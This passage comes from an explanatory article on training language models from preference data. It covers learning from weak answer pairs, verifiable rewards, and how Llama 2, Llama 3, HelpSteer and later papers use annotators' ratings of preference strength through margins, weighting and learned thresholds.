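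The researchers proved a version of this for a simple yes-or-no classifier. A student classifier with 70% accuracy can improve by learning to prefer the labels of a teacher with 60% accuracy to those of a teacher with 55% accuracy. This works for most pairs of teachers when the data has many dimensions, because the teachers' errors then rarely line up with the student's. The student improves only for a limited amount of training, after which it starts to pick up the teachers' errors.

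### From weak pairs to a full recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe from 2024. Its developers fine-tuned a Llama 3 base model on demonstrations, then trained it with DPO. For the DPO stage, they collected answers to 271,000 prompts. Many of the answers came from models with around 70 billion parameters, and scoring the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. DPO raised the 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0.

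The cheaper version always treated answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as preferred and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as rejected, without anyone judging the individual pairs. The resulting model scored 63.4. In a similar trial, another open model, OLMo 2 7B, also matched its original recipe, scoring 55.0 against 54.8.

When the researchers varied the Qwen models, SFT helped only if the demonstrations came from a model stronger than the one being trained, and stronger demonstrators helped more. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model still produced a larger gain than SFT on answers from a 72B model. However, the setup gave DPO an advantage, because the starting model had already had SFT on strong answers and had less left to learn from more of them.

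Training on comparisons that paired the 72B model's answers with the 32B or 14B model's made the student worse. Both answers in those pairs were probably much better than anything the student wrote, and training made the student less likely to produce either.

These experiments show that a model can learn something from a comparison that it doesn't learn from the preferred answer alone, used as a demonstration. They don't settle how a developer should spend an annotation budget, because DPO trained on two answers per prompt and SFT on one, and models wrote the answers, which costs far less than having people write them. The benchmarks also mostly measured skills such as maths and coding, whereas the Llama 2 paper's boldest claim was about writing.

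### Demonstrations by very good writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) may be a counterexample for writing. Writers with graduate training in creative writing imitated 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In blind comparisons, both expert and general readers preferred the output of AI fine-tuned on an author's own books to the human imitations. AI detectors flagged 3% of the fine-tuned output, compared with 97% of the text from models that were only prompted.

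The study is evidence against the idea that models need comparisons to write better than skilled people. But the result stays within the limit that the Llama 2 team described, which is the skill of the best people who write the demonstrations. In this study, the 50 authors wrote the demonstrations, and the model outdid people who imitated them. Commercial models have also usually been through RLHF, so fine-tuning on books may have built on what they had learned from comparisons. In practice, the limit depends heavily on whose writing a developer can get, and it may be very high.

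### Rewards that a program can check

Llama 2 and Tülu 3 were both trained first on demonstrations and then refined with comparisons. The main difference was that paid annotators judged the responses for Llama 2, while GPT-4o judged them for Tülu 3. For maths and code, developers can replace the preference judge with a program. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the program checks whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

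Researchers can also test whether selection adds capability in RLVR, where they can count right answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that the RLVR methods of the time produced no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning, and that the trained models stayed within the limits of their base models. In terms of the invented example, they wrote more 9s and 10s but no 11s. The paper suggested that the methods might explore too little of the enormous range of possible answers, or that models might need new experience from acting in an environment over many turns.

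That conclusion applies to the methods of early 2025, and the paper left open whether better methods would go further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model when the training follows a curriculum.

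## Does it help to record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer?

Llama 2's annotators had to choose one answer from each pair, even when they could hardly tell the two apart. They then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure" than the other answer. Without the rating, a narrow choice and an obvious one would look the same in the data.

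Touvron and colleagues used the ratings to train the reward model. They changed its basic loss by subtracting a margin, $m$, from the gap between the chosen answer's score and the rejected one's:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

The team tried two sets of margins. From the strongest rating to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

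Suppose the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one. The loss is 0.313 with no margin, 0.693 with a margin of 1 and 2.127 with a margin of 3. Training pushes the scores apart in proportion to the slope of the loss, which has size $1 - \sigma(\text{gap} - m)$. The slope is 0.27, 0.50 and 0.88 for the three margins, so a "significantly better" rating, which sets a margin of 3 on the large scale, more than triples the push compared with no margin.

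Training continues to widen the gap after it reaches the margin. With a margin of 3, the push is 0.50 when the gap is 3 and 0.27 when the gap is 4.

### A small gain with side effects

The team trained the helpfulness reward model with each version of the loss and tested it on held-out comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the annotator:

| Rating | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
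|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The ratings are informative, since the reward model agreed with annotators far more often on pairs they had rated as clearly different. Training with the margin improved accuracy most on "significantly better" pairs, but it raised average accuracy by half a percentage point at best. The Llama 2 paper argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the margin more useful than the average gain suggests. However, the paper doesn't report a comparison of chat models trained with and without the margin.

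The large margin also did 0.7 points worse than the small one on near-ties, the pairs with the weakest rating. This difference is small and may be noise. If it is real, it must come from training on the other pairs, because both scales give near-ties a margin of zero.

A clearer drawback was that the margin pushed scores towards the extremes, and the large margin did so more. To see why, suppose annotators split three to one over a kind of pair, and those on both sides call their choice "significantly better". The plain loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 75%, matching the split. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 3.7, which would normally mean 98%. Rejection sampling depends only on which answer scores highest, but PPO uses the scores themselves, and Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the score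 distribution.

Large margins also applied to a smaller share of pairs over time. As the chat model improved, annotators saw more pairs of equally good answers, so the share of near-ties rose sharply over the weekly batches and the share of "significantly better" pairs fell.

### Meta dropped the margin but kept the ratings

Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 but otherwise kept Llama 2's loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team removed it after seeing "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but gives no figures.

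One plausible explanation is that a large dataset can show how strong preferences are without ratings. If one kind of answer beats another 95% of the time, the plain loss is lowest when their reward scores differ by 2.9, compared with 0.2 if it wins only 55% of the time. With enough comparisons, the reward model can learn these proportions. If so, ratings should be most useful when comparisons are scarce.

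Meta's annotators still rated their preferences on four levels for Llama 3. The Llama 3 team trained its reward model and its DPO models only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen answer to improve it, which gave the reward model a third answer ranked above the other two.

So Meta's decision is evidence against the margin but not against the labels. The paper doesn't report how much the filter helped, or whether annotators could have used the time they spent on ratings to judge more pairs.

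### Weighting the loss

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the margin with another way of using ratings. The Nvidia team collected ratings of "slightly better", "better" and "much better", numbered them 1 to 3, and multiplied the plain loss by that number:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

This has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. The difference from a margin becomes clear when the push on a "much better" pair is worked out for different gaps:

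| Current gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (badly wrong) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 (right) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A margin hardly changes how strongly training corrects a pair that the reward model has badly wrong, but it makes training keep widening the gap on pairs that are already right. Weighting concentrates training on serious mistakes. It also leaves the best gap in the three-to-one example at 1.1, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change where its minimum is.

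The team tested the three losses on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. They started one set of models from an ordinary chat model and another from a reward model they had already trained to predict the helpfulness of a single answer from 0 to 4.

| Starting point | Plain loss | Margin | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
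| Helpfulness model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Only weighting improved on the 93.0 that the helpfulness model scored before this extra training. When training started from the chat model, the margin and the plain loss tied on average, but the margin scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning.

Wang and colleagues used margins of 1, 2 and 3, much like Llama 2's large scale, so their result is weak evidence about smaller margins. They also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score, which makes differences of a point or so less reliable. The advantage nearly vanished when they built the three losses into DPO and trained chat models directly. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, the models scored 52.8 with the plain loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with weighting, each uncertain by about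 three points either way.

Cleaning the ratings mattered about as much as choosing the loss. Three to five annotators rated each pair, and their raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team averaged the three closest ratings for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those three disagreed widely or the average rounded to zero. Keeping the widely disputed pairs lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the ratings instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. Ratings can therefore help a team decide which comparisons to leave out, much as they did for Llama 3.

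Developers can also learn how strongly annotators prefer an answer by having them rate each answer separately. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 when trained on such ratings alone, slightly above the 92.7 from weighted comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combined comparisons with labels that rated each answer good, normal or bad. The labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size, but lowered the RewardBench score at every size.

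Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the weighted loss for Nvidia's larger dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They relied on the earlier result and did not repeat the test of the three losses. They also considered RewardBench no longer suitable for the best reward models, because top scores had passed 95% and formatting revealed the preferred answer in some tasks. In some maths problems, for example, only the preferred answer had its result in a box. This weakens the evidence for weighting, which came from RewardBench.

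The new dataset also revealed a problem with using any fixed scale. Annotators from one supplier often rated an answer "better", while those from another hedged more often. The two groups judged different kinds of prompt, which may explain some of the difference. But if the groups mean different things by "better", a developer can't assume that the label should always get a margin or weight of 2.

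### Learning what the ratings mean

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, had the reward model learn the scale from the data. They treat the gap between two scores as a point on a line and divide the line at a series of thresholds, with one segment for each rating. The probability of a rating whose segment runs from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

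where $s$ is the gap. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual rating, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the scores.

Suppose the segment for "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5. A gap of 1 then gives a loss of 1.4, and a gap of 5 gives a loss of 4.0. A wider gap always lowers the plain, margin and weighted losses, but training with this loss narrows a gap that is too wide for the rating.

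The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each Nvidia dataset. These are their average RewardBench scores, in per cent, using the version of the method that places the thresholds symmetrically around zero:

| Dataset | Model | Margin | Weighting | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
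| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds had the highest average, 78.5, but came first in only three of the six cases. Weighting beat the margin in five. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark designed to avoid some of RewardBench's flaws, the margin beat weighting in four of the six cases. The margin averaged 62.8 there, weighting 62.0 and learned thresholds 63.8. Whether weighting works better than a margin seems to depend on the model and the test.

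These results compare ways of using ratings but don't include the plain loss, so they can't show whether ratings helped at all. Afsharrad and colleagues did include the plain loss in their tests of the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2. Learned thresholds cut the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. When the reward model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 0.5 points higher on average, down from 3.8. The drop in the number of errors is good evidence that the ratings help, though it comes from a single model and dataset. The smaller errors are harder to interpret, because the method also limits how much the thresholds grow, which may shrink all the scores.

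Learned thresholds can also correct for annotators who consistently rate too high or too low. When the researchers shifted the ratings by one level, RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, close to the 84.3 achieved with the original ratings.

### Asking which preference is stronger

People may find it hard to use a rating scale consistently, even when they agree on which answer is better. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. The model's current gap between the two answers in the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one, so the margin adapts to each case. Training treats this margin as a fixed number because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

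The researchers tested this with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their data came with scores from AI judges, which they used to work out which preferences were stronger. For the margin and weighting, they used the differences between those scores directly. A larger reward model then judged the trained models' answers against those of a model trained with plain DPO:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out comparisons (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) |
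|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | – |
| Margin from scores | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Weighting by scores | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Adaptive margin, random pairing | 71.1 | 62.4 |
| Adaptive margin, equal representation | 80.0 | 57.8 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality. Weighting was slightly more accurate than the margin but had a much lower win rate. The last two rows differ only in how the researchers paired up the comparisons. With random pairing, the model learned from strong preferences more often, while the other method represented every preference equally. Equal representation made the model much more accurate on weak preferences but less accurate on strong ones, and its answers were worse. This supports Touvron and colleagues' view that the clear cases matter most. The results also mean that the small accuracy gain in Llama 2's own test could have understated the value of the margin.

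In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini judged directly which preferences were stronger, using a sample of 5,000 comparisons. The adaptive margin won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for the margin from scores and 50.7% for weighting. Chittepu and colleagues used no human annotators in either experiment, so they did not test whether people find it easier to compare two preferences than to rate one. To compare two preferences, people would also have to read four answers instead of two.
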